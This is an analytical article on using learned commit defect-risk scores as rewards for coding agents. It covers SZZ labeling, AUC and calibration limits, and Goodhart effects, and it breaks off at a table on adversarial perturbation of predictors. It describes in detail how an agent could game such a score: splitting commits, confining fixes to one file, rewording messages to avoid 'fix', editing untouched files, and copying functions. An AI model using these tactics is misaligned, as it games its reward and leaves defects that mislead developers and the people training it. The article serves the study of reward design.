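# Using a Learned Defect-Risk Score as a Reward for Coding Agents: How the Score Gets Gamed

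## Commit-risk scores and why they are tempting as rewards

A commit-risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a commit (a recorded set of changes to a code base) will introduce a defect. The model computes the score when a programmer submits the commit, mostly from the changes themselves and the project's history. Researchers built these scores to help software teams decide which changes to review more closely. Teams now also receive code from coding agents, which are language models that take a task, edit files, run the tests and propose the result to the project as a pull request. Developers train these agents by rewarding good work, and a commit-risk score is an attractive reward because it correlates with defects and is available within seconds. An agent trained on it might introduce fewer defects, but it might also just learn to write commits that score well.

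Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a large Python project. It corrects the faulty function and renames it because the old name was misleading. It updates the calls in two other files but misses one in a maintenance script that no test covers. The tests pass and a maintainer merges the patch. Four months later, somebody runs the script and it crashes.

Defects can take much longer than four months to come to light. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues) measured this delay in ten open source projects. It ranged from one day to 4,210 days, about eleven and a half years, and the median for each project was between 15 and 416.5 days. Delays can be long even with heavy automated testing. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open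 source programs with malformed input, which found a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its fix. Developers typically applied the fix within two days of detection, so nearly all of the delay came before the bug was detected.

Neither a merge nor passing tests can replace waiting to see whether defects appear. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests from agents and concluded that merge success does not reliably reflect code quality. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that none of the rewards it compares guarantees correctness beyond the specific test cases. A training run that updates its model thousands of times cannot wait 324 days for each update, so a reward that accounts for defects has to use a prediction of them.

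### Fourteen numbers about a change

Just-in-time defect prediction scores each commit's defect risk on submission. Older methods predicted which files or packages would prove faulty, often long after anyone remembered writing them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard form, using more than 250,000 changes from six open source and five commercial projects. It describes each change by fourteen metrics in five groups. Diffusion is how widely the change spreads over the code base, and size is how much code it alters. Purpose is a single yes-or-no metric for whether the change fixes a defect. History covers the files' past, and experience covers the author's past work.

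The table shows the fourteen measures for the agent's patch, using abbreviations that *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) also lists. The commit is invented, but the values for entropy, NDEV, AGE, NUC and REXP follow worked examples in Kamei and colleagues. The patch changes 30, 20 and 10 lines in its three files, and the agent commits through the account of the developer who runs it.

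| Group | Metric | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | NS | subsystems modified | 1 |
| | ND | directories modified | 2 |
| | NF | files modified | 3 |
| | Entropy | evenness of the spread across files | 0.92 |
| Size | LA | lines added | 40 |
| | LD | lines deleted | 20 |
| | LT | lines in the files beforehand | 900 |
| Purpose | FIX | defect fix or not | 1 |
| History | NDEV | developers who changed these files before | 2 |
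| | AGE | average days since the files last changed | 4 |
| | NUC | distinct earlier commits that last changed them | 2 |
| Experience | EXP | author's earlier commits | 10 |
| | REXP | the same, with recent ones weighted more | 6 |
| | SEXP | author's earlier commits in this subsystem | 7 |

Entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the modified lines in file k. Shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give 1.46, and dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3, gives 0.92. REXP divides each year's commits by one plus their age in years and adds the results, so three commits this year, four last year and three the year before come to 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6. FIX is crude. Kamei and colleagues searched the commit message for words like "bug", "fix" or "patch", or for a defect number.

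A logistic regression then turns the metrics into a probability. It takes the logarithm of each metric except FIX, multiplies every value by a weight fitted to past commits, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Kamei and colleagues dropped or rescaled metrics that nearly duplicated one another and classified a change as defect-inducing when the probability exceeded 0.5.

Nothing in the table depends on what the code does. Forty added lines of comments would count the same as forty added lines of logic, and the forgotten script doesn't appear because the agent never edited it.

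Later models take the text of the change as input. According to *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026), DeepJIT (2019) and CC2Vec (2020) learned from commit messages and code changes together, and JIT-Fine (2022) combined a pretrained code model with the hand-made metrics. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) describes a recent open source tool, which is a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters. It accepts up to 22,000 tokens of message and code and returns a risk probability. The old metrics still appear as coarse labels at the start of the input. For example, the number of files touched might be given as "very low".

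Reading a commit's text helps only with defects visible in it. Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example of a commit that moves a configuration file to another package without changing its contents. The commit looks harmless, but the build fails because another file still refers to the old location. Their system keeps a running graph of the whole project to catch such cases. They also cite a 2021 result by Zeng and colleagues, in which a simple model using a single code churn metric matched far more complex ones. This raises some doubt about how much the text models have learned beyond the size of a change.

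### Where the labels come from

Fitting any of these models requires labels for which past commits introduced defects. Nobody recorded this at the time, so researchers reconstruct it, usually with SZZ, a procedure named after its inventors' initials. SZZ searches commit messages for signs of a bug fix, then checks each candidate fix against the project's bug tracker. It then uses the version-control history to find the earlier commit that last altered the lines the fix changed, and labels that commit defect-inducing.

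SZZ mislabels the agent's patch. The eventual fix changes one line in the maintenance script, and the version history traces that line to the commit that added the call, perhaps years earlier, when the call was correct. SZZ labels that earlier commit as bug-introducing, and the agent's commit enters the training data as clean. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) uses a renamed function as its example of why line tracing fails, and cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of bug-introducing commits shared no file with their fix.

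They also measured SZZ's errors on 79 Java bug fixes whose messages named the commit that introduced the bug. Basic SZZ found 52 of the 79, a recall of 0.658, but it also wrongly flagged 134 other commits, for a precision of 0.280. Newer variants mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A coding agent that could explore the repository freely did much better, with 0.767 precision and 0.776 recall. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases where the agent had disagreed with the reference answer at least once, and found that the reference was wrong in seven and ambiguous or incomplete in nine. In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit added a bug that had no effect until a later commit triggered it, and it isn't obvious which of the two "introduced the defect". Changing only the algorithm that compares file versions also alters the SZZ output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes,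 according to work that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites.

Labels can also come from sources other than SZZ. For one commercial telephone-switching system, Kamei and colleagues could use root-cause analyses by the project's experts, which are better evidence than SZZ but take far more work. Reverts, where a team undoes a merged change, are easy to count, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses them to compare how much upkeep different agents' code needs. But teams also revert changes for reasons other than defects, and they fix many defects without reverting anything. Companies that record production incidents can trace them to the changes that caused them, as Meta does for its Diff Risk Score. These labels capture the failures a company cares about most, but they miss the many bugs that never cause an incident.

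None of these sources records an event that marks a commit as clean. A commit is labeled clean if no one has traced a defect to it within a set waiting period. Cabral and colleagues chose 90 days, by which point roughly half or more of the defect-inducing commits had been found in eight of their ten projects. Defect-inducing commits not found by then are labeled clean. A longer wait would catch more of them, but the project changes in the meantime and older examples become less useful.

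The delay also complicates judgments about agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applied SZZ to pull requests from agents and from people, and found that those from agents were less likely to contain a bug-inducing commit in every period. It suggests better models as one reason for a decline over time. But bugs in recent code have had less time to be discovered, which alone would make the measured rate fall.

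### What a good AUC promises

Papers on defect prediction usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective commit scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. KG-Commit and DRS-OSS both rank commits reasonably well, with KG-Commit reaching 0.809 on eleven Apache projects and DRS-OSS reaching 0.895 on a larger Apache benchmark.

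The AUC doesn't measure how often a flagged commit is defective. At the operating point that Sayedsalehi and colleagues report, DRS-OSS catches 84% of the defective commits with a precision of 0.491, so about half of the commits it flags are clean. Their figures imply that it flags roughly one clean commit in five. That is tolerable in their test data, where about a fifth of commits are defective, but if only 2% were defective, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 8%. Defect rates that low do occur. About 2.5% of changes to the telephone-switching system induced a defect, and 2.28% of the cases in Kato and colleagues' fuzzing data were positive.

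False alarms hardly matter when people review the flagged changes. In the open source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, the model flagged an average of 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 were defective, and a team can live with about two needless reviews a day. When the score is used as a reward, no reviewer dismisses the false alarms, so each one pushes the agent away from a harmless change.

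A more serious gap is that the AUC is calculated across commits from many different tasks, while training compares several attempts at the same task. A model could get a high AUC by giving higher risk scores to commits for harder tasks, such as rewriting the scheduler rather than correcting a typo, even if it couldn't distinguish a buggy rewrite of the scheduler from seven correct ones. The published AUCs don't separate these two abilities, and only the ability to compare attempts at the same task is useful in a reward.

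The errors aren't random either. Kamei and colleagues found that defective changes touching few files were among those their models were most likely to miss.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it defines a distribution over the agent's possible actions in a given situation. The policy attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an update makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy it started as. Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to optimize. The agent makes n attempts and the one with the highest score is kept, with no change to the model. Both methods favor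 whatever the score favors, but training also builds that preference into the model.

With a risk score in it, the reward would look like this:

R = T − λs

The reward is T − λs, where T is the task reward, s is the risk score of the agent's commit, and λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of risk. T is commonly based on the test suite. For instance, the coding model in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gets its full task score only if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. If T is 1 for such a patch and 0 otherwise, then with λ = 0.5, a passing patch with a risk of 0.4 earns 0.8, and one with a risk of 0.1 earns 0.95. With λ = 3, the first patch earns −0.2. An empty patch with no risk would earn 0, so the agent would get a higher reward by leaving the bug unfixed.

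Depending on the training method, the risk score can have a large effect even when λ is small. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group passes the tests, T is the same for all of them and the subtraction removes it. Only the differences in s remain, multiplied by λ, and the division cancels λ. So once an agent passes its tests reliably, all the learning on those tasks comes from differences in the risk score, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.005.

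A risk score can be used in training, in selection, or in a merge gate. In selection, the agent might write eight patches, and the one with the lowest risk among those that pass goes forward. A merge gate blocks a commit or sends it to a human when the score exceeds a threshold. DRS-OSS is used this way, and Sayedsalehi and colleagues report that extra scrutiny for the riskiest 30% of commits would cover 86.4% of the defective ones. A gate is probably the mildest of the three uses when humans write the commits. But an agent that may revise and resubmit until its commit gets through is doing a kind of best-of-n selection against the score, and if the merged commits later become training data, the gate unintentionally becomes a training reward.

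As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have used a commit-risk score as its reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards into test results, coverage, similarity to a reference solution, retrieval quality and learned preferences. A risk score would belong with the learned evaluators, and the most similar ones in the survey are models that judge whether a vulnerability repair is sound or generated code is secure. *FLARE* (2026) uses a similarly named "risk-calibrated" reward for coding agents, but it measures risk for individual steps of the agent's run, not for the defects a finished commit might cause. A company may have trained on a commit-risk score without publishing the work. The case for or against such a reward therefore has to rest on indirect evidence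 from the predictors themselves and from other learned rewards.

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Here the regularity is the link between the proxy reward and the true defect rate. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training pushes up, and it rises as s falls. The true defect rate is the share of tasks whose finished change introduces a real defect. Because it counts tasks rather than commits, it doesn't change when an agent only packages the same work into commits differently. Among past commits by human developers, the risk score and real defects go together, and the AUC measures how closely. An agent under training stops producing commits like those, and nothing in the way the risk model was fitted ensures that the link survives.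 When the proxy improves so far that the true goal stalls or gets worse, researchers call this overoptimization, and experiments on language models have traced it in some detail.

The link between a metric and defect risk can be loose even before anyone optimizes the metric, as developer experience shows. In the models of Kamei and colleagues, more experience went with lower risk in three of the open source projects, but with higher risk in two others and in one commercial project. They point to an earlier study that also found more defects from experienced developers, presumably because those developers took on the more complex parts of the system. If that is right, the metric partly measures who gets the hard jobs. Submitting the agent's patch through a different developer's account would then change its score without fixing the crash in the maintenance script.

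## What theory predicts: splitting changes, touching fewer files and other ways to lower the score

A commit metric can predict defects without causing them. Suppose that in one project, task difficulty leads to both longer commits and more defects. A hard task takes 400 changed lines and introduces a defect 20% of the time, while an easy one takes 50 lines and introduces a defect 7% of the time. A model fitted to the project's history correctly rates 400-line commits as about three times as risky as 50-line commits. If an agent then finishes a hard task and submits the 400 lines as eight commits of 50, the model gives each commit a risk of 7%. The chance that the task introduced a defect is still 20%, because splitting the commit changes neither the finished code nor the difficulty of the task.

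In real projects, every extra line is another chance to make a mistake, so size probably causes some defects as well as indicating a harder task. *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data* (Khan, Swati and colleagues, 2025) states the usual finding that large or complex commits are "statistically more likely to introduce bugs". Data on past commits can't show how much of that association would remain if someone changed a commit's size without changing the task, which is what the reward encourages an agent to do.

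The same problem occurs with prose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned score, uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting on its score then gives longer answers that are no better.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A commit-risk score is vulnerable to all four, though some do far more damage than others.

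Regressional Goodhart occurs even when the agent does nothing to game the score. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the attempt with the best score probably owes some of it to noise. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a selector keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk, which touches the fewest files. Part of its advantage is real, because a fix in one place leaves less to forget, and part comes from how the project happens to lay out its files. If the real differences and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, an attempt that scores ten percentage points below the average risk is only five points safer on average, which is still an improvement.

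When a score is a noisy measure of the goal, optimizing it further can become useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails make harm more likely. The gap between a commit's score and its actual risk plausibly has a long tail, since a one-line edit that turns off an authorization check can do serious damage yet has about the safest-looking metrics a commit can have.

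Extremal Goodhart appears when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For lines changed, that region is the near-empty commit. Purushothaman and Perry found in change and defect histories that a one-line change had less than a 4% chance of introducing an error. Developers presumably make most one-line changes when the job needs only one line. An agent rewarded for small commits would also make them when the job needs thirty. It might catch the exception that the bug raises and ignore it, so that the program stops crashing but starts saving bad records. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. A different process now generates the one-line commits, so the 4% figure doesn't apply to them. A commit with tiny metrics can do damage even when nobody is gaming the score. Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example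 of a moved file that breaks the build.

The eight commits are an example of causal Goodhart, in which somebody intervenes on the metric without affecting the goal. In the purest version, metric manipulation, the intervention sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. FIX is probably the easiest metric to set, since it depends only on keywords in the commit message. In the models of Kamei and colleagues, defect fixes were more likely than other changes to introduce a defect in four of the six open source projects. An agent that writes "correct the rounding of invoice totals" instead of "fix invoice bug" changes FIX from 1 to 0 without touching the code. Models that take the whole commit as input have no such feature to set directly, though an agent might still learn wording and code style that lower their scores.

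Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Breeding was a source of dead cobras that didn't matter until somebody paid for them. New files might be a similar source of low commit-risk scores. NDEV, the number of developers who previously changed a commit's files, was associated with higher risk in three of the five commercial projects that Kamei and colleagues studied. Hardly any human developer has created a file to keep NDEV low, but an agent rewarded for low risk has a reason to, since a new file has an NDEV of zero.

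The agent can learn these ways of lowering the score without planning them, because training makes any rewarded behavior more frequent, including habits the agent fell into by chance. Deliberate manipulation would be a further problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its experiments as unlikely to capture such manipulation because the models weren't capable enough, and it advises caution about extending its results to more capable models.

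### The cheapest way to a lower score

Which of these habits an agent picks up depends on how much effort each one takes. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies people who change their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant sees it and may alter the input at a cost. In the paper's example, a school knows that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting accepted, and alters the input only if that costs less than 2.

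Jury can allow for this by raising its threshold. If a book costs 0.02, a family can profitably buy just under a hundred, so a school that wants households with a hundred books of their own should ask for about two hundred. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a natural class of costs that includes this one, Jury can efficiently learn a classifier that is close to the best possible. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P equals NP.

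The same remedy fails for commit size. An agent needs only one extra command to split a commit in two, so if a merge gate lowers its size limit, agents just submit smaller commits. When a feature is very easy to change, every agent ends up meeting any limit, and the feature stops separating good commits from bad ones.

Other features are harder to change without losing reward. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, an agent that deletes code the tests exercise loses its task reward. A KL penalty also discourages changes, mainly those that require behavior the reference policy rarely shows. An agent loses little by changing commit boundaries, commit messages and untested call sites, so training on a risk reward should change those first.

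Hiding the formula probably wouldn't help much. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a classifier's rule from its decisions, and the agent receives a score for every attempt it makes during training.

In this game, Contestant's true quality never changes, so every change Contestant makes is gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption. They call a response "improvement" if it makes the true outcome better and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction. They also show by counterexample that a score built on non-causal features does not always produce gaming.

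Their example is abstract, but it fits commits well enough. Let x be how well the agent understands the code. The soundness of its change, y, equals x plus chance, and the compactness of the change, z, equals y plus chance. The reward depends only on z. The agent can raise x by reading more of the project, or raise z directly by squeezing the change into fewer lines. If it moves them by a and b, it gains b and pays

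½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

Here the sign of C₁₂ determines whether the two kinds of effort help or hinder each other. Miller and colleagues fix C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² at 1, and the agent's best response is then a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1.25 and C₁₂ is −0.75, so that reading the code makes it easier to write a compact change. The agent raises its understanding by 0.75, and soundness also rises by 0.75, although the reward doesn't measure it. If C₁₂ is instead +0.75, as it might be if compacting took time away from reading, understanding and soundness both fall by 0.75. Compactness rises by 1.25 in both cases, so nobody could distinguish them by watching the score.

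A reward for small commits could therefore make an agent better if understanding the code were the easiest way to make a commit small. Miller and colleagues also prove that finding classifiers that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which variables cause which. Fitting a defect predictor to past commits doesn't reveal those causal relationships, no matter how high its AUC is.

### Splitting one change into eight

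Splitting is simple enough to work through with numbers. Take a model with a single metric, the number of changed lines L:

p(L) = logistic(−5 + 0.6 ln L)

where logistic(u) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The coefficients are illustrative and don't come from any project's data. The form is realistic, though. It is the logistic regression on logged metrics from Kamei and colleagues, cut down to one metric. A published predictor called LApredict is much the same thing, a logistic regression that relies on the number of lines added.

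The formula gives a risk of 0.197 for a 400-line commit and 0.066 for a 50-line commit. If an agent splits the 400 lines into eight equal commits, the effect on its reward depends on how the reward combines the eight scores.

| How the reward combines the commits | One commit of 400 lines | Eight commits of 50 lines | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk per commit | 0.197 | 0.066 | splitting |
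| Highest risk of any commit | 0.197 | 0.066 | splitting |
| Number of commits above a threshold of 0.15 | 1 | 0 | splitting |
| Sum of the risks | 0.197 | 0.53 | one large commit |
| Chance of at least one defective commit | 0.197 | 0.42 | one large commit |

Two commits of 200 lines would pass as well as eight smaller ones, because the 0.15 threshold corresponds to about 231 lines and each 200-line commit scores 0.139. The last row is 1 − (1 − 0.066)⁸, which assumes that the commits go wrong independently.

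Adding up the risks of separate commits stops the agent from splitting changes to lower its score, but it also rewards the agent for bundling unrelated changes. Suppose the agent has fixed a bug in 50 lines and tidied an unrelated module in another 50. The risks add up to 0.132 if it makes two commits, but a single commit of 100 lines has a risk of 0.096. The agent therefore scores better by combining the two jobs, and the reviewer has to work out which changes belong to which.

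This follows from the exponent. For small risks, logistic(u) is close to eᵘ, so p(L) is roughly eᵃLᵇ, with a = −5 and b = 0.6 in the example. Cutting L lines into k equal commits gives a sum of

k · eᵃ(L/k)ᵇ = k¹⁻ᵇ · eᵃLᵇ

so the sum changes by a factor of k¹⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.6 and eight pieces, the factor is 8⁰·⁴, or about 2.3. The exact figure from the table is 2.7, because a risk of 0.197 isn't small enough for the approximation to be close. If b is below 1, splitting raises the sum and bundling lowers it. If b is above 1, it is the other way round. Only b = 1, where risk is proportional to the number of lines, makes the agent indifferent. The average changes by k⁻ᵇ, so splitting lowers it for any positive b.

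A fitted model would have b equal to 1 only by coincidence. Scoring the whole task as a single change would keep commit boundaries from affecting the score, but it would not prevent the other ways of lowering it.

Adding up the risks of several commits also requires risks that are right in absolute terms, which a good ranking doesn't guarantee. In *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025) tested three predictors on commits from the Qt and OpenStack projects, of which 8% and 13% were defective. They measured the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed defect rate. For DeepJIT, which reads the commit's text, the gap was 33 percentage points on Qt and 35 on OpenStack. Because so few commits were defective, most of that gap must be overestimation. If each of eight commits scores 0.25 too high, the sum is too high by 2, which is much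 larger than any real difference between ways of dividing the work. Rescaling DeepJIT's outputs afterward reduced its error considerably. LApredict was the best calibrated of the three, with gaps of 3 points on Qt and 9 on OpenStack, but an agent could lower its score just by adding fewer lines per commit.

Splitting also changes metrics other than size. EXP counts the author's earlier commits, so an agent that turns every task into eight commits raises its EXP eight times as fast. That lowers its score in any project where the model associates experience with lower risk. But if the commits touch the same file, splitting pushes the score up through AGE, the time since the files last changed. By the second commit, the file was last changed only minutes earlier, and in all six of Kamei and colleagues' open source projects a recent change meant higher risk.

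None of the figures in the table is the true risk of the split change. The model learned from commits that developers chose to make separately, so its estimates don't apply to pieces of a larger commit. If each one-line change really carried a 3% risk, splitting 400 lines into 400 commits would introduce twelve defects. But splitting a finished change adds no defects, as long as nobody runs the code between the commits. The sum therefore wrongly shows splitting as adding risk, just as the average wrongly shows it as reducing risk.

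### Forcing a four-file fix into one file

Splitting leaves the finished code alone. Pressure to touch fewer files can make it worse.

For example, an online shop might round sales tax once per order when the law requires rounding it for each item. Four files contain the calculation: the shopping cart, the invoice, the refund and the annual report. The right fix changes ten lines in each, but the bug report and the failing test cover only invoices. An agent can pass the test by adding a special case to the invoice file and leaving the other three unchanged.

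Its metrics all improve. The number of files touched falls from four to one, and the number of lines changed falls from 40 to ten. Entropy, which measures how evenly a change is spread over its files, falls from 2 bits to 0, or from 1 to 0 on the normalized scale of the fourteen metrics. In a second illustrative model, the log-odds of a defect are −3 + 0.8 ln NF, where NF is the number of files touched. The risk predicted by this model drops from 0.131 to 0.047.

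Before the commit, all four files had the same error. Now the invoice and the refund disagree, so some customers who return an order get back a cent less than they paid. The commit introduced this defect, which changing all four files would have avoided.

Copying code is another way to stay within one file. If the calculation sits in a shared function with several callers, a proper fix might add a parameter and update every call. The agent can instead paste a copy of the function next to the caller that needs the fix and correct only the copy. Nothing breaks at first, but the next person to fix a bug in the original has no reason to look for a copy that may need the same fix.

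Kamei and colleagues explain that spread-out changes are risky because the developer has to keep track of every location that needs changing. An agent that skips three of the four files it should change gets the same score as a developer who only needed to change one, because the metric counts only the files a commit touched.

Retraining the model on the agent's commits may not correct this. When someone repairs the refund calculation, SZZ will trace the bug to an old edit to the refund file, just as it traced the maintenance script crash to an old commit. The agent's commit will then be labeled a clean one-file fix.

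Touching fewer files is sometimes right. In the earlier example, the agent's patch corrected a function and also renamed it, and the rename crashed the maintenance script. A reward for low risk might have taught the agent to leave the name alone, which would have prevented the crash. The project would have kept a misleading name, but that is a smaller problem. How often the reward helps in this way depends on how many of an agent's extra edits are optional, which a file count doesn't measure.

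An agent may be able to lower its score by touching fewer files or more files, depending on whether the score measures risk per change or per changed line. In the commercial projects, touching more files raised the risk per change but lowered the risk per changed line. An agent rewarded for low risk per line would therefore have a reason to spread its edits across more files.

### Avoiding files with a past

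The history metrics describe the files a commit touches, so an agent can improve them by editing different files. Suppose the fault is in a scheduler that a dozen developers have changed, most recently yesterday. An agent can correct the scheduler's output in a file that calls it. Every other caller still gets the wrong output, but the commit's history metrics now come from a file that nobody has changed in years.

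The files that look safe differ between projects. Changes to files with more previous developers were riskier in three of the five commercial projects, but less risky in two of the six open source ones. Kamei and colleagues suggest that code ownership explains the difference. Where each file has an owner, having many contributors means that many non-experts have edited it, while in open source it may mean that more people have checked it. An agent trained on the same reward could therefore learn to avoid shared files at one company and seek them out in another project. The agent's choice of file doesn't change who owns the code or who checks it in either case.

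An agent can easily change AGE by editing an irrelevant file, because AGE is an average over all the files in the commit. Suppose the agent edits a file that changed two days ago. If it also corrects a comment in a file that nobody has touched for 3,000 days, AGE goes from 2 to 1,501. The commit now touches two files instead of one, which raises the score. But the model uses logarithms, and the logarithm of AGE rises by 6.6 while that of the file count rises by only 0.7. Other metrics aside, correcting the comment lowers the score in an open source project unless the model gives the file count more than nine times the weight of AGE.

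New files have no previous developers or earlier changes, so they avoid history altogether. Kamei and colleagues also divide the lines added by the length of the files before the change, which for a new file means dividing by zero. Whoever implements the score has to pick a value for that case, and that value determines whether new files look safe or dangerous. Putting new functionality in its own file is often good design. But if an agent puts a second version of the billing code in a new file because the first has a bad record, which presumably reflects a real problem, the project has two versions to maintain.

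### Whether smaller changes are safer

Many software teams ask for small commits because they are easier to review, leave less code to check when a test fails, and can be undone without losing other work. If these benefits are large, an agent that learns to split its changes is learning good practice, and some of what looks like gaming is improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense.

The historical data support this only in part. Kamei and colleagues found that larger changes relative to the size of the files were riskier in both open source and commercial projects, but small changes look riskier per line. They estimated what share of defect-inducing changes a team would catch if it could review only 20% of all changed lines. Reviewing changes in order of predicted probability would catch 5% in the open source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, while a random order would catch 20%. Reviewing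 them in order of predicted risk per changed line would catch 28% and 43%, because reviewers would no longer spend their time on a few very large changes.

Some of this is arithmetic. Kamei and colleagues count a change as defective or not, so a 2,000-line change with ten bugs counts once and has a low rate per line. Malaiya (2020), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, relays an older objection from J. Rosenberg that even if defects and size were unrelated, defects divided by size would fall as size grew, because size is in the denominator. The objection's weakness, Malaiya notes, is that it assumes a large module has no more defects in total than a small one.

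A more substantial explanation is that smaller pieces have more connections to other pieces, relative to their size. Koru and El Emam (2010) start from repeated findings that smaller modules have proportionally more defects, and they report strong evidence that smaller modules also have proportionally more dependencies on other modules. Refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, made the effect stronger. The analogy between modules and commits is imperfect but reasonable. Eight commits that only work together have seven boundaries where someone can make a mistake, and a reviewer who opens one commit doesn't see the other seven.

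All of this evidence compares changes that developers had already decided to make large or small. A fair test would give some people a change whole and others the same change divided, then compare the results. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports such an experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 28 professional developers and students to review the same changes to a small Java game, either as one pull request or as two with separate topics. The changes contained three defects.

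The fourteen reviewers of the single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the fourteen who reviewed the divided version found 17, a difference well within chance. The divided version led to fewer false alarms (one, against six for the single pull request), and this difference was statistically significant. Review time was about the same. Reviewers of the divided version also suggested more improvements, 19 against 7, but the number per person was so uneven that this could also be chance.

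With 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. di Biase and colleagues also cite research in which reviewers performed better on small changes, and an earlier user study in which students did better on review tasks, in a similar amount of time, when changes were separated. Even so, their result gives little reason to think that dividing a change makes reviewers catch many more of its defects. The experiment also tested a division into two logical parts, which is the kind most likely to help, rather than a division into eight slices of equal length.

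When a change is split, keeping each part to one topic may matter more than keeping it short. Tufano and colleagues (2015) studied five open source Java projects and found that commits that later needed a fix were less coherent, meaning less focused on a single topic, than clean ones. The commits that needed fixes also came from more experienced developers, so harder work may again explain part of the pattern. But coherence could plausibly prevent defects, because the reviewer of a focused commit knows what to check. The standard fourteen metrics don't measure coherence.

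Splitting a patch is a real improvement when each commit deals with one concern, builds and passes the tests by itself, and can be reverted without the others. The agent's patch with the missed call changed 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files. Suppose 25 of those lines were the bug fix and the other 35 were the rename. Splitting it by concern gives two commits, a bug fix and a rename. A reviewer who sees a commit that only renames a function has an obvious reason to look for calls that still use the old name. If the maintenance script crashes anyway, the team can revert the rename and keep the fix. Splitting it by file gives three commits. The first renames the function, and the program is broken until the third updates the last of the calls the agent knew about. Each commit looks like a small edit to one file, and none of them prompts anyone to check the maintenance script.

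The illustrative size model gives the undivided patch a risk of 0.073. Dividing it by concern gives an average risk of 0.049 and a sum of 0.098, while dividing it by file gives an average of 0.038 and a sum of 0.114. An agent rewarded for a low average would therefore divide the patch by file, and one rewarded for a low sum would leave it whole, so neither would choose the division by concern that would have helped the reviewer.

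## Experiments on the predictors: can the score move while the code stays as buggy?

An agent can exploit a risk score only if the trained predictor behind it responds to things the agent can easily change. The illustrative formulas for splitting and file counts were built to respond this way, but a real predictor, which combines many metrics or uses the whole text of a commit, may not. Researchers have tested such predictors by altering their inputs and checking what happens to the predictions.

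### Changing the metrics directly

In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024) attacked seven common classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network. Three of their six datasets concern defects, and the others concern duplicated code and review comments. They ranked the features with explanation tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Then they shifted the top-ranked features, usually one to three, by about one standard deviation and counted how many correct predictions became wrong.

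| Defect data | Features in the classifiers | Correct predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | 6 | 23.3% to 76.4% |
| Java projects | 27 | 14.8% to 53.6% |
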